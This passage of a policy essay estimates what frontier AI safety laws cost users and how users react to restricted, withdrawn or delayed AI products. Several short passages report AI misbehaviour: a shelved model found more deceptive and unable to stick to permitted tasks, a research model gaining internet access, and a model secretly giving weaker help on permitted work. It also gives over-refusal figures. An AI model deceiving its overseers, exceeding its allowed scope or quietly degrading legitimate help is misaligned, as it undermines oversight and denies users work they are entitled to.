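| 40 staff to write, test and report, at $600,000 each with overheads | $24 million |
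| Outside testers and an auditor | $20 million |
| Lawyers and New York's assessments | $6 million |
| Total | $50 million |

The cost estimate includes an auditor to err on the high side, even though neither state law requires an outside audit. Twenty million dollars is in the range of what the largest American companies pay for financial audits.

Companies would spend some of the $50 million even without the law. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers were already writing and publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law lets them meet the reporting duty with the technical documents they already release alongside new models. If a company already employed 30 of those 40 people, the law would add the cost of only ten.

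The fines give a rough check on how much companies would spend to comply. If a company owed California one framework, four quarterly summaries and ten model reports in a year and filed none of them, the maximum fine for the missing documents would be $15 million. A company that cared only about these fines would not spend more than that on the paperwork. Companies also care about their reputations and staying on good terms with regulators, so they may well spend more. They have a stronger financial motive in Europe, where a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. If any of today's laws leads to heavy spending, it is likely to be the European one.

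### How much of the cost reaches users?

Economists call the share of a company's added cost that ends up in its prices "pass-through". It depends heavily on whether the cost rises with the number of customers. A safety framework costs the same to write whether a chatbot has a million subscribers or a hundred million, while a filter that checks every message costs more as users send more messages.

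Suppose that a chatbot charging p dollars a month would have 36 − p million subscribers, and that each subscriber uses $4 of computing a month. The company's monthly profit, in millions of dollars, is

(p − 4)(36 − p) − F

where F is its fixed costs, such as the salaries of the people who write the framework. Profit is highest at a price of $20, when the company has 16 million subscribers and earns $256 million before fixed costs.

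Suppose a law adds $10 million a month to the company's fixed costs. At $20, the company is left with $246 million. If it charges $21 to recover the money, it loses a million subscribers and is left with $245 million. So it keeps the price at $20 and its shareholders bear the cost. The same is true whatever the size of the fixed cost, as long as the company stays in business.

If the law instead adds $2 a month to the cost of serving each subscriber, the best price rises to $21. The company passes on half the cost and absorbs the other half.

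The share of a cost that customers pay also depends on competition. In a standard model with five identical companies and the same kind of demand, a $2 cost to all five raises the price by about $1.67. If only one company bears the cost, the price rises by about 33 cents, because customers can go to the other four.

Real AI companies don't behave quite like the simple model, which implies that they would pass on little of the cost of paperwork. Some keep prices low to win users, even at a loss, and may treat any extra expense as a reason to raise them. Over several years, prices also have to cover fixed costs, or investors will stop funding the companies. It is therefore safer to assume that companies eventually pass on all their compliance costs.

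There is no price to raise for people who use a chatbot for free. To recover costs from them, a company would have to show more advertisements, allow fewer messages or give them a model that is cheaper to run. Users might dislike these changes, but companies often make them for commercial reasons, so in Arnold's terms any particular change might be visible without being traceable to a law.

Rival models also limit what a company can charge. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and some businesses sell access to them cheaply. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the federal testing scheme leaves these models out. If testing ever became expensive, companies with closed models would have to compete against rivals that didn't pay for it. SB 53 has no such exemption, but an open-weight developer that stays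 below its computing threshold has no obligations under it.

### Two cents or two dollars?

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. He scaled up revenue from a shorter period to a full year, so the companies' actual revenue for 2026 could be lower.

If each company spends $50 million a year on compliance, together they spend $100 million, or 0.1 per cent of their combined revenue. If they pass all of it on evenly to customers, the price of a $20 monthly plan goes up by two cents a month, or 24 cents a year.

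The answer is sensitive to the assumptions, though perhaps less than one might expect.

| Assumption | Rise on a $20 monthly plan |
| --- | --- |
| $100 million in compliance costs, $100 billion in revenue | 2 cents |
| The same costs, but only $50 billion in revenue | 4 cents |
| The same again, with subscribers who bring in a quarter of revenue paying the whole cost | 16 cents |
| $1 billion in costs, $100 billion in revenue | 20 cents |
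| $10 billion in costs, $100 billion in revenue | $2 |

An extra 16 cents a month is too little to set off mass protests. Subscription prices also tend to be round numbers, so a company is more likely to absorb a few cents than to charge $20.02.

Other changes in the market are far larger. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, says that the price of AI models, adjusted for quality, has fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. If that took two and a half years, prices were falling by about 5 per cent a month, and a 0.1 per cent increase would cancel out less than a day of that decline. Most subscribers have got a better chatbot for the same monthly price, so they don't see a falling price that a small increase could visibly interrupt.

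A cost of 10 per cent of revenue, or $10 billion a year, would be different. Nothing in the California or New York laws comes close to that, but three stronger policies might.

Liability insurance could raise users' prices most directly. If a law made developers insure against catastrophes their models might cause, and insurers thought there was a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected loss alone would be $10 billion a year. No insurer could pay a claim of that size, so the government would probably have to cap the liability, which would lower the premium. If the premium rose with the number of users, companies would treat it as a cost per customer and pass on much of it.

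Long testing before release could also be expensive. If a developer spends half its revenue on computing and a law makes it reserve a fifth of that for safety tests, the tests cost 10 per cent of revenue. The added cost could be much lower if the developer would otherwise have left some of those chips idle.

The cost of licensing is harder to estimate, because most of it would probably come from delayed releases. If a new model would bring in another $20 billion a year and the licence takes six months, the developer would lose $10 billion in sales. But lost sales don't make it more expensive to serve existing subscribers, so users would be more likely to notice a delay than a price rise.

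Even the $2 increase is small next to the costs that have provoked revolts. The French diesel tax rise would have cost a driver who filled up every week about €11 a month, and many drivers had no other way to get to work. A chatbot subscriber who resents paying $22 can cancel, use a free version or switch to a cheaper rival. She would notice the increase, unlike higher sugar prices, but to blame the law she would also have to learn that it had caused the increase. A company could tell her, for example by adding a "regulatory fee" to the bill, as American telephone companies do.

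Users might gradually pay more for compliance measures whose cost rises with use. Suppose a developer, to keep a promise in its framework, runs a second model to check every conversation, and this adds 5 per cent to the $4 of computing that a subscriber uses each month. The extra 20 cents is ten times the cost of the paperwork. Developers already run such filters for their own reasons, so only the cost of any checks they added because of a law would be due to that law.

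### Do the laws protect the companies they regulate?

So far, frontier AI regulation looks like what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, in which a few companies pay and the whole public benefits. But R Street argues that AI safety rules benefit the biggest companies at consumers' expense, which would put them with sugar under client politics.

The argument starts from the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists campaigned to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers quietly welcomed the ban because it closed the legal shops. In R Street's version, the Baptists are AI safety advocates, whom it regards as mostly sincere, and the bootleggers are the leading AI companies. Those companies face fierce competition, and R Street cites research finding that the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with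 another ten close behind. A complicated law costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs a big one, so it could keep newcomers out. The incumbents could then charge more, while the advocates' moral case hid how the incumbents benefited.

A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If a law requires $5 million of paperwork, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1 per cent of its revenue complying, while a company with $50 billion spends 0.01 per cent.

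Today's laws, however, mostly exempt the companies that R Street worries about. A start-up that never trains a model with 10^26 operations has no duties under SB 53's frontier rules. A developer that trains such a model but has less than $500 million in revenue has a shorter report to write and does not have to publish a framework. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists this change among its amendments. SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that skips its report doesn't face a penalty under that provision. A company that has just crossed the $500 million line could most reasonably complain, since it has all the duties of a company a hundred times its size. Even so, a few million dollars will not keep out a competitor that can afford to train a frontier model.

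R Street has better evidence in Washington. Officials showed the unpublished federal testing scheme to the large companies they had invited to the White House. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that this favours those companies because a newcomer cannot prepare for rules it has never read. Stan also reports that groups on both the left and the right want the document published. The September accord carries a similar risk because it suggests that the companies' voluntary steps may later become law. If they do, six of the industry's largest companies will already have built their systems around the requirements.

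But the same officials exempted open-weight models from the scheme. If the big closed-model companies had written these rules to suppress competition, they would have wanted them to burden cheap open-weight competitors.

The incumbents also don't seem to share a single goal, whereas sugar growers all want a high price for sugar. According to Gao, OpenAI wants a single federal standard to replace state laws, and its head of global affairs has described getting several states to pass similar laws that Congress could then adopt nationally. Anthropic wants mandatory testing and would let the government block dangerous models. It also opposes overriding state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models themselves and warn that such restrictions would hand the market to a few closed companies.

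Anthropic's requests for stricter rules on itself are weak evidence of its motives, since a company might make them either to handicap its rivals or because it thought its products might be dangerous. The content of the rules is better evidence. A rule that costs the biggest developers more than anyone else is a poor way to protect them.

The way legislators weakened the state laws also fits entrepreneurial politics. California cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. New York cut its maximum fines by nine tenths, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also dropped a requirement for outside audits. Wilson would expect this when the companies that pay are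 few, rich and well organised, but it is not proof, because the companies were not alone in objecting. Hochul's stated complaint was that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Entrepreneurial politics is therefore the better description of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but licensing could change that. If every developer needed approval before releasing a capable model, the companies with the most lawyers and the best government contacts would probably get it first, and R Street's argument would be much stronger. A rule against releasing open-weight models would help companies with closed models even more.

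R Street's argument also implies that reduced competition could cost users more than compliance does. If less competition let companies charge just 5 per cent more, the $20 plan would cost an extra dollar a month, or 50 times the two cents for paperwork. But a subscriber would be even less likely to trace that dollar to a law, because her bill might never go up. It might only fall less than it would have with more competition, and she couldn't see the cheaper plan that a missing competitor would have offered.

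## Do users revolt when an AI product is restricted or withdrawn?

Subscribers might not notice paying two cents more a month, but they would notice if their chatbot stopped working. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It found that 49 per cent of US adults use AI chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024, and that 24 per cent use them every day. That is about 65 million daily users in a country with roughly 270 million adults.

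| What people use chatbots for | Share of US adults | Roughly how many people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching for information | 42% | 113 million |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | 68 million |
| Medical advice | 20% | 54 million |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 27 million |
| Companionship | 4% | 11 million |

Thirty-eight per cent of people with jobs use chatbots for work. Most users seem to value chatbots as tools, since about six in ten say chatbots make them more productive and only about one in six say they make them happier.

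Many users also have another chatbot to turn to. Pew asked about seven brands, and the shares of adults using each, including 44 per cent for ChatGPT and 24 per cent for Google's Gemini, add up to 116 per cent. Since only 49 per cent of adults use any chatbot, the average user has tried more than two. If one product disappeared, most people could do much the same things with another.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

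Italy is the clearest case of a democratic government taking a popular chatbot away from a whole country. On 1 April 2023 the national data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The authority was enforcing European privacy law, since no frontier AI law existed yet. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

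Italians could easily trace the loss to a public body, and some complained. Software developers wrote online that they had lost a tool they used every day. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the decision disproportionate. His party, Lega, had gained from Milan's diesel ban four years earlier. But the complaints did not grow into a mass movement during the four-week block.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the block affected programmers, who had more to lose than most, using records from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. The first version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared Italians with Austrians and French people and found that Italians published about 50 per cent fewer software releases in the first two working days after the block. The drop was from a low base, since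 a developer had only about a 2.4 per cent chance of publishing a release on any given day. It appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and releases returned to normal within days. Broader measures of the developers' output showed no significant change.

The pair later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covers more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output, though Italians closed fewer "issues", which are reports of bugs or requests for changes. Less experienced users became slightly more productive, perhaps because the ChatGPT of 2023 often produced faulty code and beginners couldn't spot the faults. *Beyond Code* (2025), which measures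 output differently, reports an 8.7 per cent fall in Italian developers' productivity immediately after the block. The studies disagree on whether the block did harm, which suggests that any harm to programmers was modest.

People also found ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches for VPNs and use of Tor, free software that hides a user's location, jumped within days. *Beyond Code* reports that VPN searches returned to normal once the block ended. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout.

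Italy's month-long block of ChatGPT in 2023 is weak evidence of how people would react now, because ChatGPT was only four months old and few people relied on it for work or leisure. The share of US adults who had used it rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 44 per cent in 2026. A similar block today would affect far more people and disrupt far more of what they do.

### The fight over GPT-4o

The largest protest over the loss of an AI product came after a company, not a government, withdrew it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days and had an unusually warm tone. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that there was no transition period and that old conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5.

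Users were furious when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. In one Reddit post, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user accused OpenAI of "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history" and said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. The post received 10,000 upvotes. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore the model for paying users. A few days later, he said the company would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed GPT-4o again.

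Protesters posted on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o, and several researchers have studied their posts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another said that losing it without notice was a huge blow to a creative business.

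The proportion who wrote about attachment seems to vary by language. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) looked at 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78 per cent of the Japanese posts but 38 per cent of the English ones. These figures cover only people who chose to post about losing GPT-4o, so they don't measure how many ordinary users felt attached to it.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which tests the protesters' complaint that later models were colder, goes further and suggests that the protest was grief, not a rational judgement about lost abilities. That seems too simple, because users gave both emotional and practical reasons. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a relationship, 31 per cent its style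 or the quality of its answers, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equal alternative. The exact shares are uncertain, because Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts and has so far checked only part of the sorting against a human reader. But the mixture is plausible, since someone can grieve for a chatbot and also be right that it wrote better stories.

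Being forced to switch probably made people angrier. In Lai's sample, 31 posts used words such as "forced" or "imposed", and about half of them also demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15 per cent of posts that barely mentioned a loss of choice. But 31 posts is a very small group, and people who already think in terms of rights may be more likely to use such words. A legal order to withdraw a model would also force users to switch, and would presumably provoke more anger if it came without a transition period than if users had a long warning.

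### How big was the protest?

In a document from May 2026, the #Keep4o Community (2026) claims more than a million posts for the campaign. Wu's total is far smaller, partly because it leaves out replies and reposts. The posts Wu counted came from 6,270 accounts, which wrote about ten each. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts. OpenAI had reported about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so fewer than one user in 100,000 wrote a post that Wu counted. Many more must have been annoyed without posting on X, but a few thousand very committed people produced most of the visible campaign.

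OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o was a better test of users' strength. On 29 January 2026 it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had since made newer models warmer and given users more control over their tone. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the number at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1 per cent of all 800 million weekly users, the number would be about 800,000. Both figures understate how many people liked GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

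Wu found that protest posts on X peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February, above the level of the previous August. Protesters flooded the live chat of a podcast on which Altman was a guest, and some tried to build copies of GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for developers, where the model was still available. In a press release, the #keep4o Community (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

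The company gave in to the first protest but ignored the second, which was louder. The most likely explanation is that the first removal hit everyone at once and without warning, including people who merely preferred the old model. By February most of them had moved on, leaving a small group who cared intensely. Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* counted 21,900 signatures shortly after the retirement. The British petition against the Online Safety Act collected about 25 times as many in one country.

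The remaining campaigners were still active in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). The latest proposal, from one supporter, is for OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that people could run it themselves.

The protesters rightly blame OpenAI, since the removal was a commercial decision. Among the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, 46 per cent asked the company to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42 per cent asked for access to GPT-4o. Some protesters have also looked to government for help. In its May document, the campaign cites a survey of 645 people that it says researchers prepared for state attorneys general. People who lost an AI product because of a company's decision may therefore want more regulation of AI companies, at least rules that protect customers.

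Users also dislike some safety measures. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. In about a fifth of the posts in Wu's collection that made demands, users objected to such changes or to other restrictions on the model's behaviour. A law on how chatbots should treat distressed users could require similar measures, which would give the same people a reason to be angry with legislators.

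### When a companion app changes

In October 2025 Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats from 25 November, with chats limited to two hours a day until then. The company said that minors made up less than a tenth of its roughly 20 million monthly users, so up to two million teenagers stood to lose a feature many of them used heavily.

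No law required the ban, but several families had sued the company over harm to their children, regulators were asking questions, and two senators had just introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors. On Reddit, many teenagers were angry or heartbroken, while some said they had been hooked and felt relieved. They mostly blamed the company, and sometimes the parents who had sued. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with one of the characters, said the ban had come too late.

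This split between teenagers and parents matters politically because the people who lost the product can't vote, and the best-known parents in the debate wanted tighter limits. As with the British age checks, many adults accept the aim of protecting children even when the rule is a nuisance. Lawmakers couldn't count on the same acceptance if they took these chats away from adults. But relatively few adults would notice, as only 3 per cent told Pew that they use Character.ai.

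It can be hard to tell a regulator's decision from a company's, as with Replika, a companion app aimed at adults. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of risks to children. Around the same time, the company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Lai cites research in which users described the change as the death of their companion. It is unclear how much the Italian order influenced the company. Users were angry mostly at the company, which soon restored the old features for existing customers.

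### Limits on dangerous uses

Companies have also restricted models because they could be misused. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), in April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, to vetted partners working on defence. Anthropic now offers two versions of the same underlying model, according to its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

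Anthropic chose the split, and almost nobody lost anything by it because the public never had an unrestricted Mythos. Most people only missed out on a gain, which people tend to mind less than a loss. An ordinary user who asks Fable for a recipe or a cover letter has no reason to know that Mythos exists.

The safeguards can still get in the way of legitimate work. In June 2026 the software developer Jonathon Ready read in Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 that the company had made the model less helpful to people building advanced language models. Users could find out when a safeguard had affected an answer about hacking or biology, but for these requests Fable would give worse help without telling them. Ready objected in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) that ordinary companies now train small AI models too. He had trained one himself for a travel app, and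 if Fable gave him bad advice, he couldn't tell whether it had made a mistake or a safeguard had weakened its answer.

Anthropic said that these hidden limits affected 0.03 per cent of developers, which is far too few for a mass backlash. A complaint rate would be a poor check on that figure, because people can't complain about a restriction they don't know about. Hiding a limit removes most of the irritation at the time, but gives everyone who finds out a reason to distrust the product. Ready was angry about all his future work with Claude rather than a particular refusal.

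Visible refusals reach more people. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that filters that block help with dangerous weapons raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase small enough to be chance. If the increase was real, someone who has five conversations a day would get about seven extra refusals a year. That would be a small annoyance, since they could often rephrase the question or try another chatbot.

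Refusal rates vary around the average, however, and a chemistry teacher or a security engineer will trip a filter much more often than somebody planning a holiday. These people can explain exactly what they have lost, so they are likely to complain convincingly. Schemes like the one for Mythos are an obvious remedy, since they give vetted professionals access while the filters stay on for everyone else. OpenAI has admitted that its models sometimes refuse unnecessarily or preach, and it promised to improve them in the post that announced GPT-4o's retirement.

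Identity checks could bother many more ordinary people. In most countries, OpenAI has introduced software that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, and adults it misjudges may have to prove their age, for example with a selfie. If the software were wrong about 1 per cent of 800 million users, it would inconvenience eight million people. Unlike a weapons filter, it could affect someone who only asks for recipes. British experience suggests most people would put up with such a check, but it is probably the safety measure occasional users would be most likely to notice.

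In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, roughly as Italy had done with ChatGPT. But only 6 per cent of American adults had told Pew that they used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, compared with 44 per cent for ChatGPT, so a similar order against ChatGPT could have affected about seven times as many people.

### Would the anger spread?

Companion users and occasional users respond too differently to losing an AI product for one answer to cover both. Someone who uses ChatGPT twice a week to look things up can quickly replace it, but for a person who believes that her companion exists only inside one model, no other model is a replacement, however good it is. In Wu's collection, only 2 per cent of posts were mainly about finding an alternative.

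Wilson's theory helps explain why such a small group protests so loudly. Companion users each lose a lot, so, like sugar growers, they have a strong reason to organise. Occasional users are more like shoppers who pay slightly too much for sugar, and each loses too little to bother. But companion users lack the growers' money and are scattered around the world. The posts Wu studied were in 38 languages, so an American senator who angered everyone who wrote them would lose very few votes.

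The group could become more important as it grows. Pew's 4 per cent already amounts to about 11 million Americans, although many of them may use chatbots for company only occasionally. Naito argues that safety changes become politically and commercially harder to make once people are attached to a model, so companies and regulators should act early. GPT-4o's history only partly supports this. OpenAI kept the model in ChatGPT for six more months because users were attached to it, but still retired it despite fierce opposition, and most customers carried on with the replacement.

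A law would provoke wider anger if it took away something that occasional users couldn't easily replace. Withdrawing one model would rarely do that while users could switch to a competitor's chatbot or the same company's next model. A rule that made every chatbot noticeably worse at once would be more likely to anger them, because switching wouldn't help. Italy came closest to this in 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT at a time when there were few rivals, but the block lasted only a month, and people who were determined to use ChatGPT could reach it through a VPN.

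## Do users mind when new AI features arrive later?

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. When the company removed GPT-4o a year earlier, angry users organised within days. Customers had never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so they could not miss it in the same way.

Loss aversion is one reason to expect people to be less angry when a product never arrives than when a company withdraws one they use. Another is that people who never had the product have no habits to change and can only imagine what it would have done for them.

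People resent a delay more easily when they can see others using the product. In *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966), the British sociologist W. G. Runciman gave four conditions for feeling deprived of something: you don't have it, you see somebody else who does, you want it, and you think you could feasibly have it. The "somebody else" can be your past self, or the person you expected to be by now. Anyone who loses a product therefore meets the second condition, because they used to have it. Someone waiting for a product meets it only if other people already have it or the company has promised it.

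So a rule that slows AI equally everywhere should cause less resentment than one that slows it in one country, even though the world loses more from it.

### Late launches in Europe

Europeans have often had to wait for AI features that Americans were already using. The table lists some of the main cases, with each delay counted from the American launch.

| Feature | Delay in the EU | Law blamed |
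| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard chatbot (2023) | Nearly 4 months | Data protection |
| Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp and Instagram (2023) | About 18 months | Data protection |
| Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results (2024) | About 10 months in the first EU countries | No single law |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode (2024) | About 1 month | No single law |
| Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, on iPhones (2024) | About 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
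| OpenAI's Sora video generator (2024) | Nearly 3 months | No single law |
| Apple's live translation through AirPods (2025) | About 3 months | Digital Markets Act |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones (2026) | No date set | Digital Markets Act |

Data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation, limits how companies may use personal information, for example to train a model on people's posts. The Digital Markets Act is a competition law that requires the largest technology platforms to open their systems to rivals. Of these laws, only the AI Act places safety duties on the developers of frontier models.

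These cases offer little support for critics' claim that the AI Act already discourages companies from launching products in Europe. All the delays that began in 2023 and 2024 had ended before the act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Where companies or regulators named a law, it was not the AI Act. In the three cases where they named none, a company might still have waited because it was unsure what the act would require.

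Siri AI, a new version of Apple's voice assistant that can act across many apps, is the best test of public anger because Apple told customers that the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) was to blame for its delay. In June 2026, Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* announced that the assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, notes that this delay, unlike the first, had no end date. Mitchell (2026), in *Siri AI Delayed Indefinitely in the EU for iOS 27*, reports that Apple also held back several features from its 2024 software because of the DMA, and that some were still missing in June 2026.

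The dispute is about access for rival assistants. European regulators want them to be able to read messages, make purchases and control other apps if Siri AI can. Apple argues that this would be dangerous because attackers can hijack an AI system to steal passwords or photos. It proposed an intermediary, called Trusted System Agent, to let competitors use these functions safely. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI first and phase in the intermediary over 18 months, but says the European Commission refused.

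Europeans can use Siri AI on Apple's Mac computers, which strongly suggests that the AI Act is not the obstacle. The AI Act has no exemption for models that run on laptops, whereas the Digital Markets Act covers Apple's iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's. Someone in Paris with a new Mac and a new iPhone can also see what the phone is missing by comparing the two.

By Runciman's conditions, Europeans should resent this delay more than most. They can see other people using Siri AI, and Apple tells them they would have it too if regulators were more reasonable. But *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) reports that the Commission disputes Apple's account on a question-and-answer page, and ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) describes the same quarrel. Someone who follows the dispute may conclude that Apple is the one refusing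 to launch.

Users don't agree on whom to blame either. *I chose Apple because the other players have proven time and again* (Evans, 2026) found TechRadar's readers split over whether to blame Apple or the EU. In Germany, *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (Nicolas, 2026) found the sharp tone of Apple's announcement more remarkable than the delay itself, and reported that critics saw it as a deliberate attempt to pressure the EU. The assistant was still missing from European iPhones on 6 October, when *Siri AI sur iPhone* (Rahmoune, 2026) said that Apple wanted to frustrate consumers so that they would press Brussels to give way.

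If that was Apple's plan, there is little sign so far that it has worked. Press coverage describes arguments in comment sections, but there seems to have been no large protest or petition, and no prominent poll on whether Europeans mind. This is only weak evidence that they don't. Pollsters rarely ask about a single phone feature, and by early October the new software had been out elsewhere for only a short time. People may also be annoyed without doing anything about it.

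Europeans waited about a year and a half for Meta AI, with no visible movement to demand it. When it arrived in WhatsApp in 2025, many users complained that they couldn't remove its button. Most of the delayed features had substitutes. An iPhone owner without Siri AI can still ask the ChatGPT app a question, though the app can't control the rest of the phone as Siri AI can.

### Delays for safety

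In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their own work for safety reasons. No frontier AI law ordered these delays, but a stricter law might cause similar ones, so customers' reactions to them give some idea of how customers would react to such a law.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model was more deceptive and had trouble sticking to permitted tasks. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). Customers expecting a new flagship model in October therefore waited only about a month longer.

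OpenAI also paused training twice. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reported a two-week pause in August that affected some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

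Anthropic's delays could last longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve, and gave no date for resuming.

Customers don't seem to have mounted anything like the #keep4o campaign over any of these decisions. Their chatbots kept working during the training pauses, and an eleven-day pause months before a model's release is almost impossible to notice from outside. It is too early to judge the reaction to Anthropic's halt, which is only days old. Subscribers had received a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, three weeks before the announcement, so they have little reason to feel deprived yet.

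That could change if the halt lasts for months while OpenAI and Google keep releasing better models. Anthropic's customers would then be in much the same position as European iPhone owners, able to see what they were missing, but they could simply switch to a competitor. If a law delayed every company, users might notice less because they would have no better models to compare theirs with, but those who did notice couldn't switch.

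### The subscribers' lawsuit

The clearest customer protest against a slowdown was a lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to improve their models more slowly, and want to represent a nationwide class of people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

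Six days earlier, Amodei had published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for the leading companies to coordinate limits on the speed of AI progress. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. The complaint treats the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges private cooperation, including a working group of company representatives that had met regularly since July.

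Most antitrust cases over prices depend on evidence of a secret deal. In the lawsuit described in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs instead rely almost entirely on executives' public statements. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, while Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that these remarks show the companies knew they were taking a legal risk and went ahead anyway.

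The claim of harm is unusual too, because no subscription price went up. The plaintiffs argue that a subscriber pays partly for steady improvements, so if the companies agree to slow them, she gets less for the same money. In the complaint, they call this a "quality-adjusted overcharge".

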